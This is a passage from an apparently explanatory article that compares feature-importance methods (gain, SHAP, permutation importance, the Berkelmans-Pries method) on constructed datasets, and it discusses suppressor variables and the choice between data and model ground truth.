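| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |

Model B is the same as Model A except that it adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. Cough therefore has a larger effect in B, while Fever has the same effect in both.

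The tree for Model A splits on Fever first and then on Cough. An earlier version of the paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), measures gain as the drop in mean squared error, which is easy to check by hand. Predicting the average of 20 for everyone gives an error of 1,200. The split on Fever reduces the error to 800, so Fever's gain is 400. The splits on Cough reduce it to zero, so Cough's gain is 800.

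In Model B, Cough is the more informative symptom and the tree splits on it first. That split reduces the error from 1,425 to 800, a gain of 625 for Cough. Splitting on Fever then removes the remaining 800. Cough's score has dropped from 800 to 625 although its effect has grown, and it now ranks below Fever.

This happens because 80 of the points require both symptoms, and gain gives most of the credit for this joint effect to the feature the tree splits on second. The extra 10 points moved Cough to the top of the tree, so it received less of that credit.

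The two symptoms are interchangeable in Model A, so the tree could also have started with Cough, in which case Cough's gain would have risen from 400 to 625. But adding one point for fever to both models breaks the tie in A, and Cough's gain still falls from 800 to 625.

Lundberg and colleagues compared several other scores on the same pair. The Saabas method, a local method for trees, follows one person's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected output at its split. In the table, the "one person" scores are for somebody with both symptoms, and the permutation scores use mean squared error. All the scores can be calculated from the model outputs above.

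| Score | Cough in A | Fever in A | Cough in B | Fever in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 800 | 400 | 625 | 800 |
| Number of splits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Saabas, one person | 40 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| SHAP, one person | 30 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| SHAP, average size | 20 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 |

The two local methods, SHAP and Saabas, differ only in which feature orders they use. For a person with both symptoms, Cough adds 20 points in Model A if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. In Model B, it adds 25 or 45. Fever adds 20 or 40 in both models. SHAP averages over both orders, so Cough rises by 5 and Fever stays the same. Saabas uses only the order in the tree. Cough comes second in Model A's tree and first in Model B's, so its Saabas value falls from 40 to 25.

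Lundberg and colleagues recommend SHAP, citing a proof that no other method of its kind is consistent and also produces scores that add up to the model's output. Other researchers have since used truth tables to argue against Shapley values. Permutation importance also ranks the symptoms correctly on this pair.

### The criticised scores in current software

Gain is still in everyday use. The documentation for version 0.16.0 of ELI5, a Python library for explaining models, lists gain as the default score for XGBoost and the number of splits as an option. Its explanation of the three available scores includes no warning about consistency.

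However, ELI5 defaults to the average gain per split, so the counterexample depends on whether splits that achieve nothing are counted. Each tree contains one, such as the split on Cough among people without fever in Model A. If these splits count, Cough's average gain rises from 400 in Model A to 625 in the other tree, and the counterexample fails. If the software removes them, as it often does, the average gain falls from 800 to 625, and the counterexample works.

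Other documentation does warn its readers. SHAP's *Census income classification with XGBoost* computes three of XGBoost's built-in scores on one model and notes that they all contradict each other. DSPA3's *Importance Depends on the Question*, an interactive teaching page, lets students add a 20-category noise feature and see how it affects impurity-based scores such as Gini importance.

The SHAP page also states that consistency means SHAP values "will order the features correctly". But the guarantee only covers one feature's score for one prediction as the model changes, while the usual global ranking averages the absolute values of many such scores. If a feature's score for one person rises from −5 to −3, as consistency requires, its absolute value falls.

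## What happened when 468 methods were put through eighteen tests?

Each of those counterexamples revealed a failure in one or a few measures. Pries and colleagues ran eighteen tests on every classification method for which they could find code or easily write it. They had also designed their own method and proved that it has several properties. The tests check whether other methods share those properties, so the results are easier to judge if you know how the method designed by Pries and colleagues scores features.

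### A score based on shifts in probability

The method is the Shapley value already worked out for XOR, with the average shift in the target's distribution, divided by the largest possible shift, as the value function v. Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, proposed this measure of dependence for general use. In symbols,

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_{s} p(s)\sum_{y}\lvert p(y\mid s)-p(y)\rvert}{2\left(1-\sum_{y}p(y)^2\right)}.$$

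Here s runs over the combinations of values that the features in S can take, and y over the values of the target Y. The denominator is the average change from learning Y itself. The result is 0 if the features in S are independent of Y, and 1 if they determine Y.

A dataset could have two columns of fair coin tosses and a third that copies one of them in each row, with a further, unrecorded toss deciding which. The copy then agrees with coin 1 in three quarters of the rows. Seeing the copy changes the probability of heads for coin 1 from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, and the probability of tails changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two changes add up to 1/2 and the largest possible total is 1, so the dependency of coin 1 on the copy is 0.5. The mutual information between them is only 0.19 bits.

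Berkelmans and colleagues wanted this result. One of their eight requirements is that a variable picked with probability p should get a dependency of p. None of the thirteen existing measures they examined met this requirement. The expected scores in the probability datasets, p and 1−p, are based on the same intuition.

The Shapley formula then divides v among the features. Suppose the XOR dataset also contains a clone of X₁. A set of features determines Y if it contains X₂ and at least one of X₁ and its clone. For any other set, v is 0. For each order in which the features can be added, the feature that completes a set that determines Y gets all the credit.

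| Order of arrival | Feature that adds 1 |
|---|---|
| X₁, clone, X₂ | X₂ |
| clone, X₁, X₂ | X₂ |
| X₁, X₂, clone | X₂ |
| clone, X₂, X₁ | X₂ |
| X₂, X₁, clone | X₁ |
| X₂, clone, X₁ | clone |

X₂ therefore scores 4/6, or 2/3, and each copy scores 1/6. Without the clone, X₁ and X₂ scored 1/2 each. Copying X₁ therefore moved credit from X₁ to X₂, although it didn't change what either feature reveals. One could reasonably prefer 1/4 for each copy and 1/2 for X₂. A method that gave those scores would still pass every test the study runs on this dataset, because none of them requires exact values.

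Copying a feature can also move credit the other way, toward the copied feature. In another of the study's datasets, three fair binary features together encode the target's eight classes, and each scores 1/3. With a clone of X₁ in the dataset, the two copies score 0.202 each (0.405 together before rounding), and X₂ and X₃ drop to 0.298. When the original features are added one at a time, the first contributes 0.57, the next 0.29 and the last 0.14. Having two copies of X₁ makes it more likely that one of them is added early, when the contribution is larger. On XOR, the first feature added contributes nothing, and a second copy of X₁ makes it more likely that X₂ is the one that completes the pair and gets the credit.

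### The methods, the datasets and the counts

The study's list of methods has 202 numbered entries, although its text refers to 196 base methods. Some entries work with several prediction models, which brings the total to 468, including the authors' own. This total overstates the number of separate ideas, because 190 of the 468 are ten methods, each paired with the same 19 models. Five of those ten come from the SHAP software package.

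Another 62 entries come from caret, an R package that gives many kinds of model a common interface. When a model has no importance score, caret scores each feature separately, as the code in Debian's *varImp.train.R* shows. For classification, caret's *filterVarImp* uses the area under the ROC curve. With two classes, this is the chance that a random row from one class has a higher feature value than a random row from the other, with ties counting half. This calculation doesn't use the model, so several entries with different model names may be the same score. The share of methods that fail a test therefore partly reflects which packages offer many variants.

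Pries and colleagues built 28 datasets in six families. They ran every method with its default settings on a desktop processor, four at a time, and allowed each up to one hour per dataset.

| Family | Datasets | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Binary system | 5 | Three binary features number the eight classes of Y; some versions add a clone or columns that determine Y alone |
| Null-independent system | 2 | Y is a coin toss unrelated to the features |
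| Increasing bins | 3 | Y has 1,000 values, and the features are exact or coarser versions of it |
| Dependent system | 3 | One, two or all three of the features each determine Y |
| XOR | 4 | Plain XOR, XOR without X₂, with a clone, and with a useless third column |
| Probability | 11 | A hidden switch decides which of two features determines Y |

Most earlier studies with built datasets checked only whether a method could tell useful features from noise, but several of these eighteen tests require specific scores. The table below gives the results for every test except the two existence tests, sixteen in all. Where the counts do not add up to 468, the remaining methods produced an error or ran out of time. The last column marks requirements that assume a particular unit for the scores.

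| Requirement | Pass | Fail | Assumes a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to 1 if the features determine Y, and to 0 if they are useless | 1 | 466 | yes |
| A feature without new information leaves the sum unchanged | 92 | 369 | |
| Equally informative features get equal scores (symmetry) | 45 | 421 | |
| No score is below 0 | 438 | 29 | |
| No score is above 1 | 200 | 267 | yes |
| A score is at least the feature's own v divided by the number of features | 97 | 370 | yes |
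| No score exceeds v for all features together | 132 | 335 | yes |
| Null-independent features score 0 | 283 | 184 | |
| Only null-independent features score 0 | 97 | 370 | |
| A feature that determines Y scores 1 and two useless ones score 0 | 31 | 413 | yes |
| No feature scores higher than one that determines Y | 141 | 326 | |
| A coarser version of a feature does not score higher | 241 | 98 | |
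| Adding a clone does not raise the original's score | 365 | 58 | |
| The order of the columns does not matter | 172 | 288 | |
| XOR features score one half each | 13 | 421 | yes |
| Probability datasets give p and 1−p | 5 | 459 | yes |

The authors' method passes all eighteen tests. Five others tie for second place with eleven passes: Cramér's V, the gain ratio, a consistency measure from rough set theory, and symmetrical uncertainty, which counts twice because two packages offer it. All five fail on XOR. Of the 468 methods, 424 fail more than half of the tests. On plain XOR, 353 methods give X₁ a wrong score, and adding a useless third column raises that number to 369.

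Pries's doctoral thesis, *Fundamentals of Data Science* (2023), reprints the study with the same numbers and lists the paper as submitted for publication. The research institute's record of the paper lists no journal. There appears to be no later journal version, independent replication or published reply, so the counts depend on one set of runs by the people who designed the winning method.

### What a failure refutes

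Many of the failures come from the unit of measurement. Suppose the authors' method reported percentages, so that each XOR feature scored 50 instead of 0.5. The scores would carry the same information, but the method would fail six tests because its scores would exceed 1, sum to 100 instead of 1, and differ from the exact values required in three tests. It would pass twelve, only one more than the runners-up. Failing one of these six tests refutes the claim that a method uses the authors' scale, but few methods are claimed to use it.

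For example, caret rescales importance scores by default so that the highest is 100. Pries and colleagues seem to have switched this off, since the forest scores they print don't follow that pattern, but those scores still range from about 11 to 38.

The tests also count some errors twice. In all 28 datasets, the features together either determine the target or are useless, so v for the full set is always 1 or 0. A method that gives any feature an importance above 1 therefore exceeds both the upper limit of 1 and the limit set by v.

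A method can also score useless features at a value other than zero. On the two datasets with no information, a support vector method from caret gave every feature a score of 0.5, which is the area under the ROC curve for a useless feature. If the method's scores are such areas, its failure shows only that the scale does not start at zero.

Two entries for the random forest in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, nearly pass the sum test. They fail only on datasets where the scores should add up to 0, because scikit-learn rescales a forest's scores to sum to 1 even if its trees have fit only noise. This is a drawback for an analyst who wants to know whether the features contain any information, but it matters less to one who only wants a ranking.

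The tolerance of 0.01 is also fixed regardless of the scores' units. It allows a difference of about 5% between two clones with scores near 0.2, but less than 0.1% when the scores are near 12.

Random methods rarely get that close. For example, Pries and colleagues ran a random forest twice on a dataset that contains a clone of X₁, as well as a fourth column, X₄, that determines the target by itself.

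| Run | Clone of X₁ | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 17.4 | 15.6 | 37.1 |

The clone scores higher than the original in one run and lower in the other. Their averages are 11.75 and 11.85, so the two runs give no reason to think the forest scores them differently on average. Both runs still violate exact symmetry. This refutes the property that clones get equal scores in every run, which no method with this much randomness could satisfy.

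X₂ and X₃ also count as equally informative, but X₂ scores higher in both runs, by 2.7 and 1.8, so the gap looks more systematic here. This is probably because X₄ is the square of the target's class number and the forest splits numeric columns at thresholds. X₃ separates classes 0 to 3 from classes 4 to 7, so a single split on X₄ can replace it, while replacing X₂ takes several. To separate random variation from a real preference, a tester would have to run the forest many times and compare the average gap with its spread.

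The symmetry test also depends on which features count as equal. The study treats two features as equal if they always add the same amount to its own measure v, even if they are not copies. In the binary system, the class number Y is X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃. If the class numbers are only labels, all three features are equally informative. The correlation coefficient treats the class number as a quantity and scores X₁ at 0.22, X₂ at 0.44 and X₃ at 0.87, so it fails the test. This is the right result for arbitrary labels, but if Y were an amount of money, an analyst might well want X₃ to score highest.

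The test of column order is also flawed. One of its comparisons correctly uses a binary dataset with the same columns in a different order. The others compare each probability dataset with the one in which p and 1−p are swapped. These pairs also differ in their values, although Pries and colleagues describe them as identical apart from the order of columns and rows. When p = 1, X₁ determines Y and has values 0 and 2, whereas when p = 0, X₂ determines Y and has values 1 and 3.

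The chi-squared score in scikit-learn doesn't depend on the order of the columns, but it fails the test because it depends on the features' values. It adds up a feature's values within each class and compares the sums with those expected from an unrelated feature. With 1,000 rows and p = 1, the sums for X₁ are 0 and 1,000, against 500 expected in each class, so the score is 1,000. With p = 0, the sums for X₂ are 500 and 1,500, against 1,000 expected in each, so the score is 500.

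So the 288 methods that failed include some that depend on column order, some that depend on how the values are coded, and some that are random. The same change of values may help explain why datasets with p below one half consistently caused fewer failures than their counterparts with p above one half, a pattern that puzzled the authors. For example, 438 methods failed with p = 0.1 and 450 with p = 0.9.

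Other tests refute a property that the method was never meant to have. If Y equals X, mutual information gives X a score of 1 bit. If a clone of X is added, each copy scores 1 bit and the sum doubles, so mutual information fails the requirement that adding a feature that brings no new information leaves the sum unchanged. Any method that scores features one at a time will fail in the same way. This refutation is correct and useful to an analyst who planned to read the scores as shares of a total, but it is not a reason to avoid using mutual information to find single features that predict the target.

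Five more methods fail the same test only because one of the two sums was undefined. Three methods pass it only because both sums were undefined, which the study counts as "unchanged".

The most informative failures are those that remain when the unit changes and results are averaged over runs. At least once, 326 methods ranked some other feature above one that determines the target, and changing the unit does not affect such a ranking. If the method examines a trained model, the ranking can still describe that model accurately, because the model may not use a feature that determines the target if it can use another one. The study does not report how many of the 326 failures are of this kind.

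### Properties that the authors' method already had

Pries and colleagues chose properties that they had proved for their own method and argued that each was desirable, so its score of eighteen out of eighteen was certain before they ran any test. The score confirms that their software matches the proofs, but it is evidence that the method is better than the others only for an analyst who wants these particular properties. Another team could start from SHAP, prove what holds for it, and build tests that the Berkelmans-Pries method fails. Pries and colleagues say that they did not aim for the fairest ranking, that the tests differ in difficulty, and that users may care about some properties more than others.

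Some items on the list are also open to dispute. One requires that no feature score higher than a feature that determines the target. A column of row numbers determines the target in any sample, because no row number occurs twice, so it would need to have the highest score or tie for it. The increasing-bins datasets come close to this case. They have 1,000 rows and 1,000 target values, so each value occurs once and the feature that determines the target works like a row number.

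Pries and colleagues warn that their method scores a feature too high if it has too many distinct values and too low if it has too few. But they do not consider it a fault that features with many values generally score higher, since such features can hold more information. Strobl and colleagues had called a similar preference in random forests a bias.

In practice, the method can handle continuous features only after they are grouped into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. Berkelmans and colleagues drew 5,000 rows of a variable and a noisy version of it, with a true dependency of about 0.621. Their estimate was too high with few bins, fell as they added more, and then rose again. The later study therefore used only discrete data. The exact calculation also requires v for every set of features, and 20 features have more than a million sets.

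A feature can have a large v and still predict the target poorly. In the increasing-bins datasets, the coarsest feature has ten values and narrows the target down from 1,000 values to 111 in nearly every row. Its dependency is 0.89 because it rules out 89% of the values, but somebody who knew only this feature would guess the target correctly in 1% of the rows.

Conversely, a feature can change the probabilities for Y while v stays the same, as in the earlier 40-row dataset. Pries and colleagues give their own example, in which all four combinations of two binary features are equally common.

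| X₁ | X₂ | Chance that Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

Knowing X₂ changes the chance that Y is 0 from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4. Knowing X₁ as well replaces the 3/4 with 5/8 or 7/8, but the average shift from 1/2 is still 1/4, so v remains 0.5.

The authors call this counterintuitive because X₁ allows much better predictions in some rows. In fact, knowing X₁ doesn't change the best guess for Y, but it shows how far to trust that guess. The guess is right in 87.5% of cases when both features are 1, and in 62.5% when only X₂ is 1. A doctor deciding whether to order another test would want to know the difference. Mutual information reflects it, since knowing X₁ reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y from 0.81 to 0.78 bits.

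Pries and colleagues write that they are unsure how this affects their importance scores, but the scores for this dataset can be calculated with the Shapley formula. X₁ alone has a dependency of 1/8 and adds nothing after X₂, so it scores 1/16. X₂ scores 7/16. X₁'s score comes entirely from the order in which it is added first, and doesn't reflect its effect on confidence once X₂ is known. Pries and colleagues suggest replacing the measure of distance between probabilities, or using a version of the dependency function that also tests for conditional independence. Either change would alter v, so they would have to recheck which properties still hold.

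## Should importance reflect the data or the model?

Pries and colleagues derived all their expected scores from the data, without using a trained model. This is data ground truth, in which a feature's correct importance depends on how it relates to the target. In model ground truth, it depends on which features change the output of a particular model. The two often agree, but a good model sometimes has to use a feature that by itself gives no information about the target. The same scores can then pass a test based on one kind of ground truth and fail a test based on the other.

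### A feature that contains only noise

Suppose a sensor measures a signal Y, which is 0 or 1, but noise adds 0 or 1 to its reading, X₁. A second sensor measures only the noise, and its reading is X₂. Signal and noise are independent fair coin tosses, so the dataset has four equally common rows.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

X₂ takes each value once in each class, so on its own it doesn't help predict Y. X₁ determines the class when it is 0 or 2, but when it is 1, both classes are equally likely. A classifier that uses only X₁ is therefore right 75% of the time, while one that subtracts X₂ from X₁ recovers Y exactly. X₂ is a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction only by removing noise from X₁.

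The table below gives importance scores for both features of the classifier that computes X₁ − X₂ and picks class 1 if the result is above one half. The SHAP calculation fills in unknown features with values drawn at random from the whole dataset.

| Score | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance, in share of wrong labels | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP, average size | 0.5 | 0.5 |
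| Method of Pries and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If only features related to the target should count as important, mutual information passes and the other methods fail. The results are reversed if every feature that changes the model's output should count.

SHAP's scores for single rows are even more lopsided. In the third row, where X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0, X₁ scores 0 and X₂ scores one half. The average of X₁ over the dataset is 1, so a reading of 1 doesn't move the output away from its average. SHAP therefore attributes the whole prediction to X₂, the sensor that never receives the signal.

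Even ground truth based on the data can be defined in different ways. X₂ adds information about Y once X₁ is known, so it is not null-independent. Pries and colleagues would therefore fail a method that gave X₂ zero importance.

Suppressors also occur in ordinary data. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts for age, even though age alone doesn't predict the disease.

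### The same problem with normally distributed noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common methods score a suppressor when the noise follows a normal distribution. The class z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. Feature 2 is again independent of the class, but it helps to predict the noise in feature 1. The best classifier subtracts the predictable part of that noise, which is c(s₁/s₂)x₂. With the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, this gives

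$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \Big(1 + \big(c\,s_1/s_2\big)^2\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the feature that contains the signal. This weight is useful because subtracting the noise raises the classifier's accuracy from about 87% to about 97%.

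For permutation importance, with squared error as the measure of loss, Wilming and colleagues obtain

$$\text{importance}_1 = 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2, \qquad \text{importance}_2 = 2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2.$$

In the example, feature 1 scores 1.91 and feature 2 scores 0.51. Shuffling either feature stops the noise from cancelling, and the resulting damage adds the same term to both scores. The rest of feature 1's score, 1.41, comes from its link with the class. If the noise terms are uncorrelated, c is 0 and feature 2 has no weight and no importance.

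Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably remove suppressors. Permutation importance always ranks feature 1 higher in this setting, but ranking by the size of the weights can put feature 2, the suppressor, first. If the variance of feature 2 is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the weights become 0.40 and −0.91. Wilming and colleagues warn that somebody could take such weights to mean that the suppressor is twice as important as the signal.

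### Which methods give a suppressor zero

Wilming and colleagues judge methods by the statistical association property. A method has this property if a non-zero score for a feature always means that the feature is statistically associated with the target. In symbols, where eⱼ is the score of feature j,

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y,$$

and the crossed-out sign means "is not independent of". On real samples, the score has to differ from zero by more than chance would explain. Since feature 2 is independent of the class, any method that gives it a non-zero score violates the property.

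The next table shows what several methods compute for feature 2, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 as before.

| Method | What it computes for feature 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's weight | −0.71 |
| LIME | The weight in a fitted linear model | Proportional to −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, with zero as the reference | Weight times value | −0.71x₂ |
| SHAP, with unknown features filled in at random | Weight times distance from the mean | −0.71x₂ |
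| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error with the weight set to zero | 0.25 |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output after setting the feature to a given value in every row | Line with slope −0.71 |
| M-plot | Average output over the rows that already have that value | Flat line at 0 |
| FIRM | How much the M-plot varies | 0 |
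| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the model's output | 0 |

Counterfactual explanations also violate the property. They identify the smallest change to an input that would flip the prediction, which here alters both features. With Shapley values, the result depends on the value function. Wilming and colleagues find that feature 2 gets a score of zero if the value of a set of features is the sum of each feature's weight in the full model times its correlation with the target. The score is not zero if they fit a separate model for each set.

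The pattern approach gives feature 2 zero importance because two effects on its covariance with the output cancel. Feature 2's positive correlation with the noise in feature 1 raises the covariance, and its negative weight lowers it by the same amount. The M-plot is flat for the same reason. Wilming and colleagues point out that the methods that give zero all use the correlations in the data, while many of the others use only the model.

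But the cancellation requires a well-trained model. In the four-row dataset, suppose a poor model just outputs X₁. The covariance between X₂ and this output is 0.25, so the pattern approach gives X₂ credit, although X₂ is unrelated to the target and the model doesn't use it. The M-plot is no longer flat either, because the average output is 0.5 when X₂ is 0 and 1.5 when X₂ is 1. Haufe and colleagues claim the property for the pattern approach and its extensions only under well-defined conditions.

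A useless method can also satisfy the property. For example, a method that assigns every feature zero importance never credits an unrelated feature. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient.

Before deriving these formulas, Wilming and colleagues ran a benchmark in 2022 on linear data with 64 features and the same kind of suppressor. Because they had built the data, they knew which features were associated with the target. Most of the methods they tested highlighted suppressors as important.

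Choosing a simpler model doesn't solve the problem, since even a linear model gives suppressors weight. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show the same for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and are often considered easy to interpret. They extend the pattern approach to these models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends it to local explanations of non-linear models.

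### The case for data ground truth

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use importance scores usually assume the statistical association property, knowingly or not. A doctor might check a diagnostic model by comparing its most important features with medical knowledge. If age has a high score but is known to be unrelated to the disease, the doctor may reject a model that is working well. The doctor may instead trust the score and conclude that age matters for the disease.

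Checks for discrimination can go wrong in the same way. Sex or race can have a high score in a hiring model even if the model doesn't favour one group. The model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature, such as a test score that differs between groups for reasons unrelated to job performance. The attribute then has a large weight because it makes the output less dependent on group membership.

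*Feature salience* (2026) describes a similar case with watermarks in images. If a watermark appears mainly in images of one class, a classifier may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the object, which researchers call shortcut learning. A watermark that is equally common in all classes can still get a high importance score if the classifier uses it to remove unwanted variation. A developer can't tell from importance scores alone which has happened.

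The scores can also mislead people who want to change an outcome. A counterfactual explanation might recommend changing a suppressor, which would change the model's prediction but not the real outcome, because the suppressor has no effect on that outcome.

The usual checks on explanations won't reveal the problem either. Many of them remove a highly scored feature and test whether the model becomes less accurate. In the four-row dataset, removing X₂ lowers a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a method that assigns importance to X₂ seems to be right.

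These arguments are convincing for anyone who would conclude from a high score that the feature itself is related to the target. They are weaker for scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues also discuss this use, and mention diseases that might depend on a complex interaction of several unknown genetic factors. But if two genes affect a disease only in combination, as in XOR, a method with the statistical association property must give both genes a score of zero.

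Haufe and colleagues also acknowledge that people have different questions. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. If the developer deleted X₂ because it has no mutual information with Y, the model would lose a quarter of its correct predictions.

### The case for model ground truth

Others start from the fact that the explanation is meant to be about a model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates this with the opposite of a suppressor. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂, but in the data both features are binary and always equal, so x₂ is as informative as x₁.

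SHAP's value function is the model's expected output given a set of known features, and it has two versions. The conditional version averages over the rows that have the same values for the known features. The marginal version keeps the known values and fills in the others from the whole dataset, even if the combination never occurs.

If both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is 1/2 to divide.

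| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional version gives each feature 1/4, while the marginal version gives x₁ 1/2 and x₂ nothing. Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result wrong because changing x₂ never changes the model's output. Statistical association doesn't help here, since x₂ is associated with x₁ and with any target that x₁ predicts.

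Their argument relies on distinguishing the properties of a real object from the numbers that somebody feeds into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. To find the effect of one input, a method should therefore change that number and leave the others alone.

In the sensor example, if the real noise rises from 0 to 1, both readings rise by 1 and X₁ − X₂ stays the same. If somebody overwrites only the number in the X₂ column, the output falls by 1. Haufe and colleagues discuss an almost identical example and ask what it means for a model to "use" a feature if the output doesn't depend on that feature in practice. An engineer responsible for the sensors could answer that the second sensor might break. If it started reporting random values, the classifier would get a quarter of its predictions wrong, which is what X₂'s permutation importance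 measures.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also adopt model ground truth in their 2026 test framework. In their view, a correct explanation identifies the features that influence the prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. A user needs such an explanation to discover that the model relies on them.

The marginal version also has a weakness, since it may evaluate the model on impossible inputs. Filling in X₂ at random in the sensor data produces rows such as X₁ = 0 with X₂ = 1, which can't occur because the reading can't be lower than the noise it contains. The resulting score describes how the classifier would behave on inputs it would meet only if a sensor failed.

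### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version of SHAP is right in general. They tested both on two tasks where people want different things from an explanation.

For the first task, they trained a logistic regression model on LendingClub loans to predict which borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP scores and replaced as many as ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal scores than with the conditional scores. The marginal scores are therefore more useful to rejected applicants who want to know what would change the model's decision.

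This result was largely guaranteed. In a linear model with weight βᵢ for feature i, the marginal SHAP score is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where μᵢ is the feature's average. That is also exactly how much the model's output falls when somebody sets the feature to its average. So the experiment shows what marginal scores measure, but it gives no independent reason to prefer them. It also says nothing about whether the applicants would become more likely to repay.

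In the other task, the researchers wanted to find genes that affect how cancer cells respond to a drug. They took real gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined the drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only one or a few genes from a correlated group. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores at each point in the ranking. If the Lasso had kept a correlated gene instead of the right one, conditional SHAP could still give the right one some credit.

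Chen and colleagues recovered the genes about as well by using marginal scores and changing the model to Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Training it took seconds, while the preparation for the conditional scores took six hours. A researcher interested in the genes can therefore get a better answer by changing either the explanation method or the model, but changing the model makes sense only because they aren't trying to explain it.

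Chen and colleagues see another use for giving importance to features a model doesn't use. They predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with the features in the model. If the omitted feature were race, an auditor could use its score to detect that other features were acting as proxies for it.

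A method can be "true to the data" in this sense without having the statistical association property. On the four-row sensor dataset, conditional SHAP scores have an average size of 0.375 for X₁ and 0.125 for X₂, so X₂, the suppressor, still gets credit. Both versions of SHAP would fail a test for statistical association.

The cases so far can be compared by three possible requirements for a non-zero score.

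| Feature | Associated with the target by itself | Adds information to some set of features | Changes the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noise reading X₂, in a model that subtracts it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Either XOR feature, in a perfect classifier | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of a useful feature that the model ignores | Yes | Yes | No |
| A column of random numbers that a model has fitted by accident | No | No | Yes |

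Many people would want to credit the XOR features but not the noise reading. None of these requirements can separate the two, because their answers are the same in all three columns.

### When the data cannot settle the answer

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the statistical association property in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *cc-Shapley*, by Martin and Haufe (2026), one of whom is a proponent of the property. They agree that methods should not credit suppressors, but they consider scoring each feature by itself insufficient, because interactions between features can contain information that no single feature has. XOR shows this, but their printed example, the product of two binary features, does not, because each feature alone changes the odds that the product is 1.

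To separate the two cases, they use knowledge about what causes what. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and U is noise. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes. But conditional Shapley values are negative for large breakfasts, as if eating more carbohydrate protected against the disease. The reason is that a large breakfast offers another explanation for a high reading. If two patients both have a high reading, the one who ate less is more likely to have diabetes.

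The negative score correctly describes how to interpret the test, but it would be absurd as medical advice. Martin and Haufe avoid a negative score by changing how the Shapley formula treats known features. They calculate what would happen if somebody set the glucose level to a certain value, rather than looking at patients who happen to have that level. A level set this way contains no information about diabetes or breakfast, so knowing C no longer helps to predict Y, and C scores zero.

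The same calculation shows that the rows of a dataset may not determine the correct scores. In the XOR example, the two features might be switches that together control whether a lamp is on. Setting one switch then leaves the other's effect intact, and the method of Martin and Haufe gives both features credit.

But the same four rows also describe simple encryption. Here Y is a secret bit, X₂ is a random key, and X₁ is the encrypted bit, which is 1 if the secret and the key differ. The key is needed to recover the secret but is independent of it. If somebody sets the encrypted bit by hand, it no longer depends on the secret, so the key gives no information about Y. Martin and Haufe's method now gives X₂ a score of zero and X₁ a non-zero score.

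Their method therefore also violates the statistical association property, because it assigns importance to the switches, neither of which is associated with the lamp by itself. It also requires the user to know the causal structure and to assume that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones. A tester who builds a dataset can specify the structure, but an analyst with real data rarely knows it.

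### What a verdict has to specify

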